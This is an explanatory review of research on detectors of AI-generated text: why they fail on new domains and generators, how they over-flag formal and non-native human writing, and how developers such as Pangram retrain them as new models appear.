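*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, by Xia, Stańczak and Roth, looks for a single cue that might explain most failures and that developers could remove. The researchers took 3,000 human texts from each of four domains (scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions). Seven open models wrote a counterpart to every text under six prompting strategies. One prompt gave only basic details such as a title and a length, another added three human examples, and another made the model criticise and revise its own draft. The researchers removed obvious giveaways such as "Certainly!", bullet points and section titles. They fine-tuned a multilingual RoBERTa detector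 for each of the 168 combinations of model, prompt and domain, then did the same with DeBERTa.

Detectors were nearly perfect when training and testing conditions matched. Accuracy fell to 80–89% when the prompt with three human examples was used only in training or only in testing. The other prompts made little difference, even one that included a human text as a style example. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on Llama's text. Changing the domain reduced accuracy the most, to as low as 57% for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on reviews or on answers did better on news.

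To explain these drops, the researchers measured 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense, pronouns and readability. For each feature, they subtracted the gap between human and machine text in the test data from the same gap in the training data, then correlated this shift with accuracy. The highest overall correlation was 0.416, between the shift in past-tense verbs and DeBERTa's accuracy on new models. That shift accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. For RoBERTa on new models, the pronoun "it" had the highest correlation, at 0.385, and past tense had 0.324, so two encoders trained on the same texts may rely on different cues.

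Testing 80 unrelated features at the usual 5% level would produce about four false discoveries, so the researchers applied a strict correction for multiple tests. For new models, 15 features remained significant with DeBERTa and 28 with RoBERTa. For new domains, none remained significant with either encoder. The researchers suggest that a new domain changes many aspects of the text at once, with no single dominant cue.

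The result for domains is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation rests on only 112 pairs of training and test sets. The tests of new prompts had 1,008 pairs, so a correlation of 0.116 remained significant after the correction, while one of 0.296 for domains did not. The method would also miss a feature whose change did equal harm in both directions, because swapping the training and test sets reverses the sign of the shift and the correlation would be zero.

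All these results are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. Llama may differ from Qwen in how it uses the past tense, but also in many other ways. Showing that a detector relies on tense would require changing only the tense of its test texts.

Correlations were much higher in some individual settings. For reviews written by Llama, the shift in the number of short sentences had a correlation above 0.7 with accuracy on new prompts. But the strongest feature varied by setting. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* likewise finds that the most influential features differ markedly between two benchmarks, even for classifiers that choose from the same list of features. A developer therefore cannot assume that a list of misleading features from one dataset applies to another.

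### Switching off neurons that respond to topic

Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, tested a cause directly by changing the detector itself. They suspected that some neurons respond to the topic of a text and mislead the detector on new subjects. Their detector used BERT, the encoder on which RoBERTa is based. It has 12 layers, each with 3,072 of the neurons they studied, and a neuron's activation is a single number computed for each token. Their method has five steps:

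1. Fine-tune BERT on student essays about two topics, car-free cities and distance learning.
2. For each topic, pick five keywords that are common in its essays and rare in the others.
3. Score every neuron by how strongly its activation at these keywords affects the detector's output.
4. Keep the neurons with high scores in both human and machine texts, because they probably respond to topic rather than authorship.
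5. Set the activations of up to 50 of these "confounding neurons" to zero whenever the detector runs, without any retraining.

Accuracy on HC3's questions and answers rose from 76% to 83%. It rose by 2.1 to 3.4 points on three other outside collections, and by 1.7 points on essays about new topics. Switching off randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Over five repeats with different seeds and data splits, the average gain on HC3 was 5.2 points, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The gain is probably real, but its size varies a lot between training runs.

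The method depends on separating topic from authorship. When software chose the topics automatically, some contained almost only human or only machine texts. In a detector trained on such topics, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 5.2 points, presumably because it also removed useful information. When the detector was trained on HC3 instead of essays, switching off neurons also helped little on outside collections, changing accuracy by +0.6 points on essays and −0.2 on news.

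Topic information is also probably not concentrated in a few neurons. When Borile and Abrate scored neurons another way, switching off 10,000 of the 36,864 gave a similar gain on outside text. Their method uses keywords to find topic neurons, so it could easily miss neurons that respond to style or length. They report only accuracy, not the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

Other neurons carry information that works across generators. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected 91 to 125 of the 9,216 neurons in a BERT model that had not been trained as a detector. A simple classifier using only these neurons was 76.3% to 93.7% accurate on generator families absent from its training data, 6 to 14 points below one that used all the neurons. The most important neurons correlated moderately with simple text statistics, but the correlations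 changed sign from one generator to another, so a neuron that helps on several generators may not correspond to a single fixed cue.

### What a diagnosis can and cannot tell a practitioner

If many verdicts change after an edit that leaves the words unchanged, the detector relies on formatting, and the developer should standardise the formatting and train again. This may not be enough, because other cues can remain. In Voznyuk and Grabovoy's experiments, standardising reduced the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar sets only from 0.32 to 0.22.

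Cleaning cannot remove a cue that is a real difference in style. In three of the ten sets, average word length separated the classes, but formatting barely did. Such a difference may be useful evidence in one domain and misleading in another, so the developer has to test it in each. Human and machine text also differ in typicality, which is how predictable a text is to a language model, and this difference often carries over to new generators.

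A detector that passes every check in this section can still fail on a new source, because the checks cover only the cues that someone thought to test. Developers can use correlations, such as those with verb tense, to choose which edit to try next, but they need labelled texts from the new domain to justify changing the detector or trusting it there.

A user can apply the formatting check to a single text. If removing the line breaks from a student's essay changes the verdict from "human" to "machine", neither verdict is reliable enough to act on. An unchanged verdict may still be wrong for another reason.

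## What carries over to new generators, and the human writing it misjudges

Generators from different companies all pick likely words, so a detector can use typicality, or how predictable a text is to a language model, to recognise a generator missing from its training data. But careful, formal human prose is predictable too. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) argues that supervised classifiers recognise new generators mainly by typicality, and wrongly flag fluent, formal writing for the same reason. One of Smirnov's detectors, a fine-tuned ELECTRA, gave the median formal essay by native English speakers a 99.5% probability of being machine-written, but gave machine text sampled at a high temperature about 10.5%.

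### Splitting the detector's reading in two

Smirnov starts with an encoder that nobody has yet trained as a detector, and finds a direction in its embeddings:

1. Run machine texts and HC3's human answers through the encoder, and average the embeddings of each class.
2. Subtract the human average from the machine average, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction d.
3. For a text with embedding h, multiply the matching numbers in h and d and add them up. The sum, s = h·d, measures how far the text lies towards the machine side.
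4. Subtract that part from the embedding. The remainder is r = h − sd.

In an invented example with two-number embeddings, the averages differ by (3, 4). This difference has length 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8). A text with embedding (2, 1) has s = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and its remainder is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The calculation of d does not use predictability. Smirnov calls d a typicality direction because it is similar to a second direction, estimated from human texts alone, along which text becomes more predictable to a language model. The cosine between the two is about 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

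On this account, fine-tuning mostly amplifies a difference that the encoder already represents, and adds a remainder fitted to the training generators. The typicality part alone distinguished human text from unseen generators' text with an AUROC of about 0.72 to 0.86, close to the whole detector's 0.844. The remainder reached only 0.55 to 0.60, but it picked the right generator out of 11 about three times as often as chance would, as one would expect if it had learned patterns specific to particular models.

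### Evidence that typicality carries the transfer

If the useful signal exists before fine-tuning, a simple classifier should find it in the original encoder. Smirnov trained a linear probe, a linear classifier on embeddings from an encoder whose weights stay fixed. The probe had an AUROC of 0.752 on unseen generators, compared with 0.831 for the fully fine-tuned detector. Since guessing scores 0.5, the probe recovered 76% of the detector's above-chance performance (0.252 / 0.331). The fine-tuned detector still beat the probe on four of five encoders in this comparison.

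Smirnov then compared human and machine texts that were equally typical, as measured inside the encoder. AUROC on unseen generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58. On news like the training data, AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the detector had learned cues other than typicality, but they hardly worked on new generators.

Matching the texts on perplexity under a separate language model barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.83 after matching. Smirnov concludes that perplexity under another model is a poor measure of the encoder's internal typicality. But the direction may instead capture everything that distinguishes machine text from HC3's human answers, and predictability is only part of that difference.

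Experiments that change the text resolve some of this doubt. When Smirnov raised a generator's sampling temperature, making its word choices less predictable, 86 of 100 texts that the detector had caught passed as human. Varied separately, temperature had 2.6 to 8.6 times the effect of formality, depending on the detector. In human writing, correcting the grammar of non-native speakers' essays raised their estimated probability of being machine-written by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the increase for writing that was already fluent. Similar edits to clean newspaper text had almost no effect.

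The account works less well for recent generators. Before fine-tuning, the typicality direction had an AUROC of 0.5 or less at distinguishing text by 2025 commercial models from *New York Times* journalism. For ELECTRA it was 0.25 to 0.31, so the direction usually ranked the journalism as more machine-like. Yet 87% to 98% of the commercial models' text was more predictable than the median piece of journalism, as measured by perplexity under an outside model, so a direction that measured plain predictability should have ranked the models' text as more machine-like. The matching experiment also failed to replicate in Chinese and in Python code, where several cues distinguished the unseen generator's output.

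### How much formal writing gets flagged

The false positive rate depends heavily on the threshold. At its default threshold, Smirnov's ELECTRA detector flagged 70% of the formal student essays. With a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on Smirnov's reference human texts, it still flagged 40%. With a threshold set to catch 90% of machine text from a familiar domain, it flagged only 5.5%.

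Text from new generators tends to get lower scores, so catching it requires a lower threshold. To catch 90% of text from unseen generators, an ELECTRA detector had to flag 69% of human-written formal essays from a corpus outside its training data. A DeBERTa detector had to flag 45%, and a RoBERTa detector 76%.

Formality alone does not explain these errors. The detector also flagged 72% of scripted dialogue, which is informal but highly predictable.

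Non-native writers are not always the worst affected by false positives, although early research focused on them. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) traced false positives on their essays to low perplexity. In its main test, as Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?*, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained machine writing. In Smirnov's tests, by contrast, learners' exam essays were among the least affected at the threshold that caught 90% of familiar machine text. About 0.1% were flagged, compared with 8% of formal essays by native speakers.

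These results are compatible, because learners' writing can be predictable in its vocabulary but unpredictable in its errors. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) used the same language model to show that the TOEFL essays were more predictable than American schoolchildren's essays, but Czech essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than those by native schoolchildren. They attribute the lower predictability of the Czech essays to grammatical errors, which Czech's complex word forms may make more common.

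### Why predictability alone is the wrong score

The likelihood ratio, Λ(x) = p(x | machine) / p(x | human), is the best possible score for deciding which of two known sources produced a text x. A raw predictability score approximates only the numerator, which is how probable the text is as machine writing.

Suppose a stock formal sentence has a probability of 8 in a billion as either machine or human writing. Its likelihood ratio, the machine probability divided by the human one, is 1, so it gives no evidence either way. Suppose also that an odd sentence from a generator has a probability of 2 in a billion as machine writing and 0.1 in a billion as human writing, for a ratio of 20. Raw predictability ranks the formal sentence as more machine-like, because 8 is greater than 2. The likelihood ratio correctly ranks the generator's sentence as more machine-like.

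Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT partly correct this fault, because the baseline that each compares a text with serves as a rough substitute for its probability as human writing. To test the correction, Smirnov measured how often each score ranked a random formal human text as more machine-like than a random informal one, where 0.5 means no preference:

| Score | Formal ranked as more machine-like |
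|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.675 |
| Log-rank (each word's place in the model's list of guesses) | 0.907 |
| Binoculars | 0.454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.328 |

Smirnov also added the baseline gradually to a plain probability score, and the preference fell steadily from 0.78 to 0.51. This supports the explanation better than comparing finished detectors, which differ in several ways.

Hans and colleagues give further evidence for normalised scores. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners, both before and after grammar correction. It still misjudged some text that language models have memorised, labelling three of 11 famous texts, including the US Constitution, as machine-written.

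Normalised scores may miss more machine text than supervised detectors do. At an equal false-positive rate, Smirnov's supervised detector caught 96.6% of text from unseen generators, while Binoculars caught 15.9%. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT missed more than two-thirds of the rewritten abstracts from each of the 23 model versions. Two public trained classifiers also did badly, so that failure cannot be attributed to normalisation.

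The likelihood ratio also explains why a detector's human-written training texts matter so much. As Schnell points out, there is no single distribution of human writing. A detector trained mostly on informal answers compares a formal essay with the wrong kind of human writing.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Smirnov tried six families of interventions, and none stopped the over-flagging while keeping detection of new generators. The table gives four examples. Its over-flagging figures are for formal essays at the threshold that catches 90% of familiar machine text, except in the last row, which uses journalism and the default threshold.

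| Intervention | AUROC on new generators | Formal human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the typicality direction from a finished detector | changed by at most 0.005 | 5.5% → 4.7% |
| LEACE, which erases a direction so that no linear classifier can use it | held | up by 10.7 points |
| Penalise scores that correlate with predictability (RoBERTa) | 0.89 → 0.04 | 40% → 98% |
| Train the encoder to hide typicality from a second classifier | 0.76 → 0.16 | 21% → 32% |

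Penalties failed partly because they weakened the correlation between predictability and score across individual texts, while the harm comes from formal writing scoring higher on average than informal writing. A penalty can bring the overall correlation to zero and still leave formal writers with high scores if an opposite trend within each kind of writing offsets the difference between them.

An AUROC of 0.04 also means the penalty reversed the signal instead of destroying it, so someone with labelled texts from the new generator could notice this and reverse the score.

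Combining detectors did not help. The best weighted combination of eight detectors flagged 19.8% of formal essays, while the best single detector flagged 7.6%. Training for cues shared by several generators did not solve the problem either.

Smirnov supports these results with a proof. Suppose a detector scores text only by typicality, and let δ be the total variation distance between the typicality of machine text and of formal human text. This distance limits average recall, which implies that FPR ≥ TPR − δ. If δ were 0.5, catching 90% of machine text would mean flagging at least 40% of formal human text.

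A detector can use other information, so the proof does not show that every detector must over-flag. Smirnov found that one direction in the embeddings was enough to detect familiar generators, but unseen ones required three to ten. The proof's assumption of a single direction is therefore weakest for new generators, where the trade-off is supposed to matter most, and the claim there depends on the failed interventions.

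Smirnov also surveyed 56 deployed detectors and found that those with better transfer tended to be less fair to formal writers, with a rank correlation of −0.85. But the analysis left out 20 detectors that were weak on both measures, which by itself makes the correlation more negative. Smirnov found no detector that did well on both measures, but that result depends on the fairness cutoff of 0.5. One detector, from Fakespot, had an AUROC of 0.995 on new generators and narrowly missed the cutoff with a fairness score of 0.4955.

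### Where the trade-off holds

The 69% figure applies when both the generator and the human corpus are new. When the formal human texts came from the same domain as the machine texts, catching 90% of the machine texts meant wrongly flagging 13% to 23% of the human ones. The choice of generators also matters. In one analysis, the false-positive rate was 68% with Smirnov's main set of unseen generators, but 22% with commercial models from 2025. Even 13% is far too high for accusing students.

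Detectors built for one kind of writing can do even better. Schnell describes a study in which detectors developed for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, were nearly perfect and showed no disadvantage for non-native speakers.

Smirnov found that training on labelled formal human essays cut the share of formal essays flagged at the threshold for new generators from 68% to 42%. Labelling only learners' essays raised that share to 72%, and labelling both groups left 50% of the formal essays and 17% of the learners' essays flagged. For linear probes, a few dozen formal human texts removed the bias without reducing transfer, but errors again shifted to groups without labels. A developer therefore needs human examples from every group whose writing the detector will classify.

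Sometimes a new threshold is enough. A fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles as machine-written at its default threshold. With an adjusted threshold, it flagged 16% and still caught 90% of machine text.

Public detectors also differ in how often they wrongly flag human writing. With thresholds set to flag 5% of informal human text, the four strongest of eight detectors flagged 71% to 98% of formal essays, and the other four flagged 2% to 12%. At matched text lengths, four of six deployed detectors over-flagged formal writing. Of the other two, RADAR had an apparent bias that came from text length, and the last had no bias.

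### Evidence from other human texts

Comparisons between human corpora can exaggerate the role of style. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) found that, in a Russian collection, a text's source alone distinguished human from machine text with a median AUROC of 1.0. Formatting can have a similar effect, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy found with line breaks. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced an unusual space character with an ordinary one in essays by native schoolchildren, the share that their Czech RoBERTa-style detector wrongly flagged rose from 28% to 58%.

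Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoid this problem by comparing manuscripts by non-native speakers with professionally edited versions, using 104,752 pairs from before 2023 in which the author and content stayed the same. Editing raised the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered the share that MAGE's Longformer detector flagged from 16.7% to 7.6%. The edited texts were slightly more predictable on average, so if typicality drove both detectors, both should have flagged more of them. Heavier editing lowered the MAGE detector's scores further. The MAGE detector evidently also relies on something other than typicality, or measures typicality differently from Smirnov's ELECTRA. Park and colleagues rescaled the detectors' scores and applied one threshold of 0.5 to all of them, so the changes within a detector are more informative than the gaps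 between detectors.

Al Ali and colleagues also found that their detectors' scores had little connection to how predictable an outside language model found the text, with average correlations of at most 0.2 in absolute value within either human or machine text. Their RoBERTa-style detector flagged 66% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT but only 15% of Wikipedia articles, although the two were almost equally predictable. A simple word-frequency classifier flagged 80% of the abstracts, which suggests that unfamiliar academic vocabulary can cause detectors to mistake human writing for machine text.

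Adding random characters and spacing to the training texts, and making the same changes at test time, reduced the false positive rate on human abstracts from 66% to 35%. The detector's miss rate on text by Llama, a generator absent from training, rose from 7.3% to at most 12.6%. This is a partial counterexample to Smirnov's claim, because false positives nearly halved without any labelled abstracts and with only a modest loss in transfer. A false positive rate of 35% is still too high for any university to use the detector.

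Commercial detectors are stronger exceptions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two of them on applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants from before ChatGPT submitted about five essays each. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of these applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The detectors did not flag international applicants more often. Formal essays therefore need not trigger many false positives, but the researchers could not measure how much machine text the detectors missed.

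Nakajima and Mizuno measured Pangram's false positives and misses on scientific abstracts. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, and its miss rate on machine rewrites ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. A detector can thus avoid flagging formal human writing and still catch most text from some recent models, while missing most text from others. Because Pangram's training data are not public, this result can't show whether it avoids the trade-off or was simply trained on more formal human writing and text from more generators than academic detectors were.

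## Retraining when new models appear and human writing changes

When a new model appears, retraining a detector on its text usually restores detection. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector for each of 23 model versions, using rewrites by that version and all the vendor's earlier ones. At a 1% false positive rate, these detectors caught a median of 99.3% of the newest version's rewrites. A detector they trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any version from GPT-5 onward. But human writing also changes, and researchers can't generate new human text on demand.

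### The steps of a refresh

A developer who refreshes a detector works through six steps:

1. Notice the new model, and test the current detector on a sample of its text.
2. Have the new model generate synthetic mirrors of known human texts.
3. Add hard cases, which lie near the detector's boundary between human and machine text or on the wrong side of it.
4. Retrain on the old and new data together.
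5. Check that the detector still catches older generators.
6. Reset the threshold on human texts that played no part in training.

Nakajima and Mizuno suggest comparing vocabularies to decide which new models need attention. They count how often each word occurs in rewrites by two model versions, which gives frequency distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q) / 2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) is the sum of P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) over all words w. It is 0 for identical distributions, 1 for versions with no words in common, and 0.5 for versions that agree on half of their word use and have no words in common in the other half.

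Across 253 pairs of versions, detection transferred less well as the divergence in vocabulary grew (a rank correlation of −0.85). Detectors trained on earlier versions collapsed only on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions farthest in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. But computing the divergence requires a sample of the new model's rewrites, and anyone with that sample can run the detector on it and measure the drop in performance directly.

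The best-documented example of the mirroring and mining steps comes from Pangram Labs. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company built its detector, Pangram, from a pool of about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier. Retraining can reuse the procedure with the new model as an additional source of mirrors.

The mirror prompt depends on the domain. For a product or business review, the developers prompt the generator for a review of the same business with the same star rating and length. For an essay, the generator first writes a title for the human essay, then a new essay of the same length under that title. Some prompts also include the opening sentences of the human text, which pushes the output towards the original's style and makes the pair harder to tell apart. The developers also instruct the generator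 to leave out titles and word counts, and they filter out openings such as "Sure, here is an essay".

In Emi and Spero's experiments, adding more random pairs stopped improving performance at about 40,000 examples per domain, and accuracy stayed below 98% even with 100,000. They suspect this is because most texts are too easy to classify. If the classifier is already nearly certain of the correct label, the text's cross-entropy loss is close to zero, so training on it hardly changes the weights.

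They therefore search for difficult examples, a procedure known as hard negative mining ("negative" here means human):

1. Train a first classifier on 360,000 human texts and mirrors.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human texts and collect those it wrongly flags.
3. Sample up to 10,000 of these per domain, generate a mirror of each, and add both to the training set.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

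Without the mirrors, the classifier would train only on human examples of a difficult style and could learn to label anything written in it as human. On human texts outside the mining pool, the average FPR fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and on Wikipedia articles from 5.34% to 0.05%. The final detector still caught more than 97% of the text from each of eight models in the company's benchmark at a 1% FPR, so it had not simply stopped flagging text.

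Emi and Spero kept all email out of training to see whether mining also helps in a new domain. In one table, the false positive rate on email falls from 6.60% to 0.00% after mining. Elsewhere they report a rate of 0.8%, with about 2% of machine-written emails missed, and they do not explain the difference. After they added emails to the training data, the detector made no errors on 1,000 held-out emails. Mining in other domains seems to have helped on email, but training on email helped more.

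A retrained classifier gives different scores, so the old threshold no longer guarantees the old FPR. Nakajima and Mizuno reserved 30,925 human abstracts for setting thresholds, and Emi and Spero held back 4 million human documents to measure errors. Measuring a very low FPR requires a large sample. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram wrongly flagged one of about 5,000 human texts, an FPR of 0.02%, but that result was compatible with any true rate from 0.0005% to 0.11%.

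### Which releases break a detector

Many updates to a model do little harm to a detector trained on its earlier output. Wang and colleagues trained a multilingual RoBERTa on ChatGPT's answers to Reddit questions from March 2023, and it still worked on its answers to the same questions that September.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *EvoBench* to test systematically how detectors perform as models change, because they feared that fixed benchmarks create "a misleading sense of security". The benchmark pairs each human text with texts by several versions of the same models. For GPT-4o, *WaveDetect* (2026) lists three dated releases and the version then running in ChatGPT. The benchmark also includes models fine-tuned or pruned (made smaller by removing weights) after release. Supervised detectors are trained once, on the earliest version of each model family, and then tested on the later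 ones. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on another detector, describes detection on the benchmark as inconsistent between models and between versions of the same model.

A detector trained on the earliest version of a model can work for a long time or fail at the next release. Nakajima and Mizuno's detector trained on Qwen2.5 (September 2024) caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8 (August 2026), but their detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4. Developers should therefore test a detector at every major release rather than judge it by how recently it was retrained.

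The vendor's name is also a poor guide to whether a detector will work on a new model. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a contemporary model from Meta. Ren and colleagues found much weaker transfer when they trained a detector on Llama 3.3 70B, which caught 55% of text by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When they trained and tested on the same model, the detection rate was almost always above 89%. They classified single sentences at a threshold of 0.5, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for whole abstracts at a 1% FPR.

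Training a detector on text from more vendors barely improved its detection of GPT-5. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on text from all 11 pre-GPT-5 model versions in their collection, which came from three vendors, and it caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites. A detector trained only on OpenAI's earlier versions caught 26.6%.

### Pangram and GPT-5.4

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. Pangram's current version at the time was 3.2, announced a week earlier in *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026). When Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite scientific abstracts, Pangram labelled 34.0% of the results as AI-written or AI-assisted and the rest as human, although it was nearly perfect on their abstracts by older models.

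The company had reached the opposite conclusion the day after the release. Masrour (2026), in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?*, reported that the detector flagged 1,135 of 1,141 samples (99.5%) without any training on the new model.

Ren and colleagues are not certain why the results differ, but they suggest that their texts may have been a different length and that their prompt and data may have been unlike those in Pangram's training. Pangram's samples probably did resemble its training data, because Masrour generated them with the company's synthetic data pipeline. Masrour's first few prompts asked for emails, stories and essays written from scratch, whereas Ren and colleagues asked for rewrites that kept the content of a human abstract. A detector can do well on text written from scratch and badly on such rewrites.

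When it released version 3.3 on 13 May, Pangram (2026) told users that its detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It described the new version as three times better on GPT-5.5 Pro and more than four times better on Claude Opus 4.7. Ren and colleagues also saw a large improvement on GPT-5.4 after the May release, which came 69 days after that model came out.

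Retraining also left large gaps. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the model card for the new version, gives a miss rate of 0.00% on 48,443 machine-written academic texts. Nakajima and Mizuno tested the same version, with a later bug fix, on their rewritten abstracts. It missed 26.5% of rewrites in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences, averaged over the 23 model versions that produced them. Only five of the 23 came out after May 2026. Missing every rewrite by those five would add only about 22 percentage points to either average, so Pangram must also have missed text from models that were available when the company retrained it.

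### Keeping the old generators

Text from older models stays in circulation, so an updated detector still has to catch it. If a developer fine-tunes a classifier only on text from the new model, the classifier can lose what it had learned about the older ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues, in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, measured this with their software framework MGTBench 2.0. Their classifier first learned to name the source of an academic text, which was either a person or one of four models that had polished a person's text. They then added a fifth model, with plenty of its text but at most about 100 stored examples from before, and compared several ways of limiting the damage:

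- Learning without Forgetting adds a penalty when the classifier's outputs for the old sources change.
- Replay mixes the stored old examples into the new training data.
- Bias correction replaces the new source's raw score o with αo + β, and fits α and β so that the classifier does not favour the source it saw last.

The table gives RoBERTa's average F1 over three academic fields, where 1.0 is perfect.

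| Training | One new model | Two new models |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.599 | 0.460 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.600 | 0.460 |
| Replay | 0.663 | 0.490 |
| Bias correction | 0.662 | 0.491 |
| All sources at once | 0.840 | 0.840 |

The penalty made almost no difference. Replay and bias correction recovered about a quarter of the loss with one new model and less than a tenth with two. Combining all three techniques did no better than replay alone. Liu and colleagues also tried adding a model using only one to 20 examples, without fine-tuning. The most consistent method assigned each text to the source whose average embedding was closest, and extra examples helped little.

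These figures probably overstate the danger for an ordinary detector, which only has to tell human from machine text. A classifier that mistakes GPT-3.5's text for Llama's has named the wrong source but still correctly identified the text as machine-written. On this simpler task, the same fine-tuned encoders nearly always had an F1 above 0.97 on familiar sources. Still, the results favour keeping all the old training data and retraining on old and new data together, which a developer who owns the data can do.

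Nakajima and Mizuno found that old generators can be a problem for human-versus-machine detectors too. Their detectors for the three GPT-5.6 models, trained on no other models, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. In 41 of 104 pairs of versions from the same vendor, the detector for the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites.

They tried two ways of covering all 23 versions. The first was to run 23 specialised detectors side by side and flag an abstract if any of them did. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and a higher share of every other version's, but it wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector had a false positive rate of 1% and the errors accumulated. If the errors had been independent, the combined rate would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%.

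The other way was to train a single detector on rewrites from all 23 versions, using one rewrite per paper. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, and its median miss rate across the versions was 2.8%. But it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though it had trained on some of them. Training on every available rewrite did not help. The detector still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and its results varied more between training runs.

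Resetting the 23 detectors' thresholds jointly worked better than either alternative. At the same false-positive rate as the single detector, the group caught a median of 99.3% of rewrites, but it missed about one in six of Muse-Glimmer's. The drawback is that every text has to go through 23 classifiers, plus another for each new version.

### Drift in human writing

New mirrors do not update the human half of the training data. Because recent text may not be human, Ren and colleagues used older writing to measure how much this matters. They pretended that language models had become common after 2010, trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and their mirrors, and tested it on abstracts from each year up to 2020.

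The detector's FPR on single sentences rose from 14.1% to 26.6% over ten years in which people wrote practically everything on arXiv. The word-frequency method's estimate of the machine-written share of sentences also rose, from 2.3% for 2010 to 15.1% for 2020. Some of this drift may come from a changing mix of fields on arXiv rather than from changes in how scientists write, but a detector in use would face both kinds of change.

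Drift can also distort estimates of how many people use language models. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on 2020 abstracts and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The supervised detectors estimated more than three times as much growth in machine writing as a method that also adapts to unlabelled text. Nobody knows the true figure, but Pangram, which is trained on a large and varied dataset, gave an estimate close to the lower one, so training of that kind may be enough to offset the drift so far.

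Verified human text from after 2022 is scarce because any recent text may contain machine writing. If a developer mistakenly labels machine text as human, the classifier learns to classify machine text as human. Filtering recent text with an existing detector does not solve the problem, because it also removes human writing that the detector misclassifies as machine-written. Older text is safe to label as human, but it resembles current writing less each year.

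Machine text can easily get into a collection of human writing. Liu and colleagues accepted human articles posted before December 2023, which they give as ChatGPT's release date. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the articles from the last year before their cutoff could contain its text.

Ren and colleagues talked to prominent companies in the field and still know of no solution except paying people to write, which is expensive and produces text that differs from what people write otherwise. People may also pick up habits from the machine text they read, which would make their writing more like it.

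Recent text of known authorship is also scarce for testing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in their study. They could not verify who wrote the articles, so they could only measure how often other detectors agreed with Pangram. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram labelled human. Those may be false positives, or machine-written articles that Pangram missed.

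### The case for refreshing, and independent tests

Pangram's developers argue that a detector trained on enough varied and difficult text will recognise most new models before it has seen them, and that regular retraining will cover the rest. Emi and Spero tested the detector on seven open models that were absent from its training data, and it caught at least 99.6% of each model's text at a 1% FPR. Pangram's *Can AI Detectors Catch GPT-4.5?* advertises success on that model "without any retraining at all". When GPT-5 came out, Emi (2025) wrote in *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?* that the company had not yet seen the detector fail on any language model. Nakajima and Mizuno's results partly support this, since Pangram missed GPT-5's rewrites less often than those of the other versions they tested. GPT-5.4 and Muse-Glimmer are exceptions to the claim about unseen models, and users learn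 of such exceptions only from a test or a later announcement.

The company also promises never to flag more human writing overall in order to miss less machine text. Independent tests so far are consistent with that. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa detector on 1,992 passages from six genres, including news, novels and résumés. The machine texts came from GPT-4.1, two Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Pangram had the lowest error rates, and The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* describes clear weaknesses in the others. GPT-4.1 had been public for five months when the study appeared, so the result does not show how well a detector performs in the first weeks after a model's release.

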